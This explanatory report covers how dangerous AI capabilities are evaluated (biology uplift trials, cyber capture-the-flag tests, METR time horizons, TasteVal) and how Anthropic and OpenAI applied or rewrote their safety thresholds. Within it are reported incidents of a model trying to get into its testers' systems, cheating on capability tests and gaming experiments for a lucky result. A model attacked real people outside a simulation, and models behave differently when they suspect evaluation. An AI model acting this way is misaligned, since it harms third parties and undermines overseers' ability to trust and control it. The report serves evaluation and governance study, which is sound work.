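Anthropic ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that these showed "notable uplift" in acquiring biological weapons, a result that contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

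With so few people, even a large difference can be luck. Suppose a trial had five people in each group, and four succeeded with the model but only one without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about 10% of the time. Testers can learn more from each person by grading the work on a scale instead of as success or failure, but ten people can't represent every kind of novice. A small trial might still justify precautions, because firm proof of uplift may come too late.

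Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on paper or on a computer. Ten, from backgrounds such as English and philosophy, alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one longer task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. This comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were either making the models' answers worse or failing to ask for the best ones.

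### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with biology in a real laboratory rather than on paper. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions.

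The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody told them which materials or methods to use. The assessors didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (main outcome) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
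| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimated effect on a typical task | | | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

On the main outcome, the group with models did slightly worse, but so few people succeeded that the difference is weak evidence about the models' effect. The interval for that effect ranges from cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which is a rise from 6.6% to about 12%.

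The result for growing cells gives more support to the idea that the AI models helped, but it is statistically significant only when people who dropped out or missed too many sessions are excluded. Excluding them can bias the comparison if different kinds of people quit each group. The last row comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after the trial to combine evidence from all five tasks. Under this model, a modest benefit is likely and a more than 2.6-fold benefit on a typical task is unlikely, at least for the AI models and users of mid-2025.

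The researchers also measured partial progress. For 21 of the 22 steps in the four main tasks, a larger share of the group with models completed the step, and that group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. An eight-week trial would count unfinished work as a failure, but a malicious group with a year might eventually turn it into a finished product.

### Why good answers may not become laboratory success

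Specialists write most biology test questions, and they use technical language. They can also tell when an answer is wrong and work out what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't do either. In one task, the models frequently recommended the wrong materials, and novices with models were no better than those without at requesting the right ones, although they sent their first requests sooner.

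Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to think less highly of them, while those without models increasingly thought they were at a disadvantage.

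Some of the gap may come from participants using the models poorly. Two in five participants with models never uploaded an image. But heavier users weren't clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to close the gap.

The laboratory trial was easier than real misuse in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one process. But it may understate what a more practised group could do with later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence against assuming that a model which beats virologists on a test can turn a beginner into a virologist, but it is weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

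### Simulated cyberattacks

Testers can have a model carry out a whole cyberattack, because a simulated network behaves much like a real one and breaking into it hurts nobody. The UK's AISI uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker must retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one challenge that AISI ran 43 times with Claude Mythos 5. AISI tested the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases, so the model was less likely to refuse tasks it could do.

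Simulations matter most for attacks with many steps. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the attack 90% of the time. A model that improves only slightly on questions about single steps could therefore go from usually failing at complete attacks to usually succeeding.

AISI has tested more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports rapid improvement in AISI's results on both offensive and defensive cyber tasks. Users could also get around the safeguards in every model AISI tested, so a dangerous skill found in tests with safeguards off may still be available to a determined user when they are on.

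When a model completes a simulated attack, testers don't have to guess whether a user could turn its advice into a working attack. The result applies only to networks like the simulated one. A real company may have staff who notice an intruder, or old, unrepaired flaws that the testers didn't think to include. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, since the model might have succeeded with better tools or more tries.

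High scores can also be false because models sometimes cheat. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its capability tests and treats the number of cases it finds as a lower bound. AISI set up one cyber test incorrectly, leaving it with no solution, and the model tried to get into AISI's testing systems instead. Testers therefore have to read what a model did before they count a success.

### METR's time horizon

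For autonomy, the most widely used measure is METR's 50% time horizon. METR first estimates how long a skilled person takes to do each task in a large collection, most of them in software. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A simple form of the curve is:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

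Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, *h* is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If β is 0.6, a model with a 10-hour horizon would succeed on about 35% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long a person would take, so the model may finish a 10-hour task in minutes.

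*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

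Models did worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Time horizons measured in hours are less precise than they sound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time barely changed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is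 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Success on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% success, estimated from general benchmark scores, with two companies' internal figures. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may reflect differences in how the companies define a task, but a regulator couldn't assume from a 27-hour horizon that a model can replace an engineer for three days.

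### Choosing the next experiment

An AI researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In each of eight research tasks, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed model wrote the code and ran it. A run ended after 40 hours on one powerful chip or 120 hours in total.

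Twenty-four human experts attempted the tasks, with at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task set the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score with half the experimental compute has a multiplier of 2. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

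The multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results, measured without accounting for compute, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration. A company whose threshold depends on how fast AI research speeds up would get very different warnings from these two measures of the same runs.

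The models mostly tuned and combined methods that researchers had already published. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified with the help of an AI model contained a newly invented component. None of the human submissions did either, so the result is as much evidence about short research tasks as about AI.

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose one, which is a large part of real research. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write more than 90,000 proposals based on papers available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of human researchers, though a good idea that nobody pursued would count against a model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experienced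 researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

### A specific danger or general ability?

The laboratory trial tested a specific ability, because participants did work that resembles part of a known danger. METR's and TasteVal's tasks are much closer to tests of general ability, because writing software and designing experiments are useful for nearly any technical purpose. These skills become dangerous mainly when a company applies enough of them to developing AI.

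TasteVal's results closely follow a general-capability index, but the relationship changed in December 2025. When Jaffe and Sherburn plotted each model's multiplier against its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two straight lines, one before that date and one after, explained 95% of the variation. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. A rise of 14 points would have multiplied research efficiency by less than 2 at the old rate and by about 8 at the new one. A regulator who had set an index threshold using data from early 2025 would therefore have badly underestimated the models of 2026, which is a good reason to test the ability itself.

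Progress on these tasks also may not carry over to others. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and reward. Time horizons and TasteVal seem to measure a technical ability that is broader than any one dangerous capability but narrower than general intelligence.

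The companies' own concern is how much AI speeds up their research, and the most direct evidence of that comes from inside the companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outside researchers had unusually wide access to such evidence. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check benchmark results much more easily, but benchmarks measure the danger less directly.

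### When models outgrow a test

A test stops working as a measurement when the best models pass nearly all of it. In January 2026, METR (2026) wrote that its task collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. That March, Cotra (2026) described the effect in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers about 13 months of progress.

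The obvious response is to write harder tasks, which METR had done by November. TasteVal uses tasks on which the best possible score is far above an expert's, which should keep the test useful for longer. But long tasks are expensive to time. To time a 27-hour task properly, METR has to pay several skilled people for more than three working days each, and some of them will fail. Cotra notes that for its longest tasks, METR estimated human times more often than it measured them, so the scale tends to be least reliable for the newest models.

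When a model saturates a test by passing every available question about a dangerous skill, testers can no longer rule the skill out. A cautious company can still use that result to decide to apply the safeguards, even without knowing how far past the threshold the model is. Not knowing that distance matters more for rules meant to control the pace of AI progress.

### Tools, effort and time

A model's result depends on how hard the testers try and how they set up the test, so a company could honestly report different figures for the same model. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at several levels of effort and found its multiplier rose with the amount of reasoning. Making it keep thinking while experiments ran raised the multiplier by an estimated further 38%, but the interval extended from a 14% loss to a 118% gain, so there may have been no improvement. When they withheld the scoring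 method on four tasks, so the model had to work out for itself what a good result looked like, its multiplier fell by about half.

The usual protection is a safety margin. For example, if a 100-hour horizon would be dangerous, a company could apply safeguards at 25 hours. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, this fourfold margin would give the company about seven months. But in March 2026 the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times the central estimate, so measurement error alone could have exceeded the margin.

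Trials also take longer than the time between model releases. Hong and colleagues began theirs in June 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Two of the three AI companies released new flagship models before the participants had finished. At METR's latest doubling time, horizons would have grown more than fourfold between the trial's start and publication.

Nobody can run an eight-week laboratory trial for every release, but a few trials could show how to interpret quicker tests. If researchers tested the same models with both a trial and a question set every year, they could see whether higher question-set scores were starting to go with more success in the laboratory. Counting the steps participants complete, as Hong and colleagues did, would also reveal a difference much sooner than waiting for them to finish. Between trials, a company would have to assume that a new model helps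 novices at least as much as the last one tested.

### Models that mention being tested

Modern models write out some of their reasoning, which often mentions the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests how a model behaves, for example whether it deceives people. A model that behaves well while considering this possibility might behave differently in real use.

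During AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the simulation. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but those results could reflect either better training or the models' awareness of being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

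Tests of ability have less of this problem. A model that suspects it is being tested may do badly on purpose, but it can't fake a successful break-in if the testers check for cheating. A success therefore still shows that the model has the ability, but a failure becomes less reassuring the more often models recognise tests. Testers can respond by training the model further on the task, as the AI Futures Project suggested, or by making the test look more like ordinary use.

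In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the whole situation as a simulation. They recreated the July test and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

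## What happened when models reached the thresholds

Between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to decide whether a new model had reached one of their thresholds. Their tests seldom settled the question, and both companies sometimes applied stricter safeguards without concluding that the model had reached the threshold.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Until May 2025, all its models had the Level 2 safeguards, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. Models needed the stricter Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards if they could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model also needed them if the company hadn't yet determined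 that the model was far enough below this threshold.

Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold. Most of the results below come from the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The uplift figures come from *Claude 4*, an online summary of the card.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
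| Trial of help with acquiring bioweapons | 2.8 times the score without the model | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing viral DNA that gets past suppliers' screening | A complete working design | None | None |
| Four tests of laboratory biology | Human level on all four | Human level on three | Near human level on three |

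The uplift trial came closest to its threshold, a ratio of 2.8. People without the model scored 25% and people with Opus 4 scored 63%, each with a margin of 13 points either way. Taking those margins at face value, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), so the trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold. The virology test no longer helped either, because Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that Anthropic had judged safe enough for Level 2, had also beaten the experts.

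Anthropic activated ASL-3 anyway. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the model's better results on some weapons-related tasks and outside testers' reports that it performed qualitatively differently from anything they had tested before. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that the company wasn't certain the model was risky but couldn't rule it out. Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how exactly Anthropic had reached that conclusion. Part of the answer is that Anthropic had decided after Sonnet 3.7 to apply the safeguards to its next top model whatever the tests found, so that it could practise using them before they became necessary.

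The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block help with biological weapons. Anthropic exempted some vetted organisations from the classifiers and paid people who found reliable ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including a limit on how fast data could leave its servers. Because the weights are a very large file, the limit would slow a thief down and give Anthropic a better chance of noticing. A threshold based on general intelligence could also have triggered the security controls, but Anthropic needed a specific danger to build the classifiers around.

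Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of 42 hard programming problems and Sonnet 4 solved 15.4, so a programming score would barely have separated them. The uplift trial did separate them, but this is weak evidence for the biology tests because the two models tied on the knowledge questions. Outsiders don't know how much compute Anthropic used to train either model, so they can't tell whether a compute threshold would have separated them.

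### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT Agent, a product that could use websites and software on a person's behalf. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent was OpenAI's first product rated High for biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company chose the rating as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. *GPT-5*, the system card for OpenAI's next major model, gives the same explanation for rating that model's reasoning version High.

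*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, found that ChatGPT Agent did about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI hadn't rated High. Once OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High, it had to argue that its safeguards worked instead of arguing that the model lacked dangerous abilities, as it could with earlier models. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, praised OpenAI for choosing the rating without waiting for definitive evidence.

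A training compute threshold would not have identified ChatGPT Agent, because giving a finished model a browser adds nothing to its training compute. A general intelligence score might have risen if the tests rewarded tool use.

In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its upcoming models could reach High in cybersecurity too, and began planning as though each new model might reach that level. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* reported that GPT-5 had scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 76% in November. By September 2026 OpenAI had rated Astra Critical, which is above High.

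A general score would probably have understated that autumn's change. Under the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model would need to gain about 10 index points to go from 27% to 76% on the hacking exercise, if the exercise separated models as sharply as ARC-AGI does. The frontier was rising by about 14 points a year, or 3.5 in three months. The comparison is rough, because a test that separated models more sharply would require a smaller gain. OpenAI attributed the growing danger mainly to models working for longer without help, an improvement that training compute may not reflect.

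### Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

Anthropic's most cautious release decision in this period did not come from one of its thresholds. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small number of partners, to find and repair flaws in important software. According to the model's system card, this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that earlier versions had only listed cyber operations as an ability under assessment, and that the February 2026 version removed even that.

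Anthropic was much surer about the danger from hacking than it had been about biology, because Mythos Preview had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and turned many of them into working attacks. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had exploited a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview exploited them reliably, though nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic also ran 35 of the 40 hacking challenges in one public benchmark, and the model solved all 35 on every attempt. Outside testers reported that it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed against a simulated industrial system.

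In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi could find only one earlier model that its developer had at first withheld entirely from the public, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because of a general worry about what a text generator might do, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic could say exactly what it feared from Mythos Preview, so it could decide who should have the model first.

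A general index did give some warning. Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index showed the company's models improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ended. That might have prompted a closer look, but the uncertainty was large because few benchmarks were hard enough for Mythos. One outsider guessed that Mythos took more than 10^26 operations to train. If so, California's compute threshold would have flagged it too. Neither the index nor the threshold would have pointed to cyberattacks in particular.

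### The rewrite of February 2026

By then Anthropic had changed what its thresholds did. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day the company first made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff. An Anthropic employee has said that discussions of something like this rewrite began by January 2025, so it was not a sudden response to that model.

| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
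|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | An implied pause in training and release | A pause only in certain competitive situations |
| Safeguards for future models | Levels with required standards | Arguments that the risk is under control |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at automating an entry-level researcher | One threshold, at compressing two years of progress into one |
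| Sabotage by the model itself | No separate threshold | A new threshold |
| Regular reporting | Reports on particular models | Also a report on overall risk every 3 to 6 months |

In its old policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It gave up that commitment for two main reasons.

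Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Explaining the change, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials were too slow to settle the question. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but the case was weak when it was unclear whether a model had crossed one.

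Competition was the other reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do, such as protecting the most dangerous models against theft by powerful states. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model at the AI research threshold, or if every competitor with such a model has shown strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't matched them.

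Risk reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. In them, Anthropic must explain how dangerous the models are after safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. A report can therefore show a change in risk that no threshold would detect. In the August 2026 report, for instance, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low, up from very low, because of how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

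On February 10, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower AI research threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with the sabotage threshold, which it described as similar in spirit. It said several earlier models would already have met the new threshold. Under the old threshold, Anthropic had to make the case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, while the new one requires it only to describe its models' abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk.

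### Reactions to the rewrite

Williams and Freund, giving their own views rather than the centre's, disliked the rewrite at first but then warmed to it. They thought that dropping the commitment to pause would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But they hadn't really expected the company to pause, and the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones. They preferred an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, and welcomed the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company had published in a structured way. Their main remaining complaint was that Anthropic would largely be "grading its own homework", and they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

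Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and that its policy now contained "no commitments, only statements of intent". He quoted an Anthropic employee who had earlier insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear, and critics who said the company had used the policy to recruit people worried about safety. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break a specific promise, and promised to admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for a long time at real cost.

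The escape clause weakens the charge somewhat, but a reader of the old policy's opening sentence would reasonably have expected a pause. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in the same post, accepts that the company and many of its staff, himself included, made the commitments sound firmer than they were. He also sees an advantage in having tried them voluntarily first. Precise thresholds turned out to be extremely hard to specify years in advance, and a law that set them would have been harder to undo.

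### Later changes to the wording

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times, most recently in version 3.4, from July 2026. The company clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks it should, and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. Two other changes show how much a threshold can depend on its wording.

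Version 3.0 had a threshold for models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team backed by experts, make a novel chemical or biological weapon. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that on a very literal reading this model and many others already met the threshold, simply by making scientists more productive. It decided that this wasn't what the threshold meant, and reworded it in May. To cross the threshold, a model must now be able to substitute for one of the few leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The new wording is clearer and probably closer to the danger Anthropic had in mind, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic wrote it after deciding that its newest model was below the threshold.

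The July revision concerned the threshold for AI research, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady because something else was slowing it down. Soon afterwards, METR concluded from evidence about October that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Under the July wording, that would not by itself mean that a model had crossed the threshold.

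### Similar models, different treatment

All these cases come from two companies' accounts of their own decisions, and nobody can observe what the companies would have done without thresholds. The GPT-2 and Mythos Preview cases suggest that a company will sometimes hold back a model when no policy requires it. A company is also unlikely to announce that it overlooked a model crossing a threshold. These cases therefore can't show how often thresholds fail, or whether the ASL-3 safeguards prevented any attacks.

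Two pairs of models allow a rough comparison. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 together and applied stricter safeguards only to Opus 4, which was near the threshold, so the threshold probably influenced that decision. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and o3 differently even though they scored about the same on tests of dangerous capabilities, so something other than the scores must have mattered a lot. It may have been the agent's ability to act for its users, or OpenAI's safeguards may have been ready by then.

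The record is better evidence that the safeguards are practical. Anthropic reports that it could afford them and that having to meet the ASL-3 standard led it to build better classifiers. The company has an interest in saying this, but the classifiers exist, and it reports that some other developers have adopted similar ones.

### Would a broader measure have been clearer?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is its broadest, but it has been at least as hard to apply as the others, so narrowness doesn't seem to be what makes thresholds ambiguous. Mythos Preview had beaten nearly all the company's automated research tests, so they no longer helped show whether it had reached the threshold. The official responsible for the policy judged that it had not, mainly because, in daily use, the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic supported this judgement with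 examples, including one in which the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement.

Other evidence was mixed. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this less than doubled the speed of progress, because research also needs compute, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. It attributed the jump in its general index to discoveries by human researchers, but couldn't publish the details. Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

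A broader measure would probably still have required judgement. Anthropic had fixed lines for its biology tests, and Opus 4 scored below the most important one, but the company used its judgement to override that result and chose the safer course. A regulator could set a fixed line on a general index that most models would fall clearly above or below, but somebody would also have to decide what danger begins at a score of 160, and no experiment has yet established that.

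The more serious problem may be that the company deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also bears the expense if it has. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic's old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because the consequences would have been very expensive. The cases fit that account. Both companies treated doubt as sufficient reason to apply biology safeguards when they had them ready, while Anthropic concluded, despite its doubts, that Mythos Preview had not crossed the AI research threshold. The cases also fit a simpler explanation, that Mythos Preview really was well below that threshold. An independent reviewer with access to the unpublished evidence could help distinguish between these explanations. Under version 3.4, the trust can ask for such a review at any time. The policy requires one only if the public report omits important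 information and a model has crossed the AI research threshold, and Anthropic decides whether it has.

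## Harms and incidents that the thresholds did not name

A threshold can miss a harm because nobody listed the ability behind it, because a model does something its developer never asked for, or because many AI systems cause the harm together. A general-capability trigger, which imposes a duty once a model reaches a set score on a general index, should help mainly with unlisted abilities, since the score measures what a single model can do. The cases of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this expectation, except for specialised biology models.

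| Case | What the thresholds missed | Did a compute threshold cover the model? | Did a dangerous-capability threshold name the harm? | Would a general-capability trigger have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in widely used cryptography | An ability | Unknown, since the companies haven't named the models | Not clearly | Probably, as a reason to look |
| Models trained on DNA | An ability in a specialised model | No, under the laws now in force | Yes, but only for companies with a framework | No |
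| Break-ins during tests | A propensity | Probably, for some of the models | Partly, in OpenAI's framework | Only if it had led to better containment |
| Alleged harm to ChatGPT users | A propensity, multiplied by the number of users | Depends on the model and the law | No | Probably not |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | An effect of many systems | Irrelevant, since extra copies add no training compute | No | No |
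| Gradual disempowerment, concentration of power, mass persuasion | Mostly effects of many systems | Only incidentally | In small part | A little |

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that researchers at each company had independently found flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). Because the flaws are in the mathematics rather than in one program, the affected methods have to be replaced. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and should also withstand future quantum computers.

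The cyber thresholds focus on break-ins. OpenAI rates a model High if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A flaw in widely used encryption is arguably such a vulnerability, but a mathematical shortcut that nobody has turned into a working attack may not be operationally relevant yet. Such a shortcut fits the Critical level even less well, because that level requires working exploits or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish. OpenAI's newer governance framework, from May 2026, uses nearly the same wording. The gap may have mattered little at OpenAI, because it had rated Astra Critical in September and so already owed strict safeguards for that model.

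Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold, but it does have one for automating research "in key domains" where fast progress could threaten international security. The policy's examples are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, and codebreaking would also fit the description well. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It counts the threshold as met if a model could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. A model could break much of the world's encryption without doing either. The July version of the policy was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

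Google DeepMind's wording is broader. Version 3.0 of its framework covers models that help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. This could include help with an attack that begins with new mathematics, though someone would still have to think of testing for it.

Codebreaking would probably have met most of OpenAI's criteria for a tracked danger. The path to harm is easy to describe, and the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Some of it would be irreversible, because a spy who has copied encrypted files can read them once the encryption fails. Measuring the capability would be harder, because testers can ask a model to break ciphers with known flaws but can't write an answer key for flaws nobody has found.

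A specific warning came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They had also found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use, but they showed that a model could contribute to original codebreaking.

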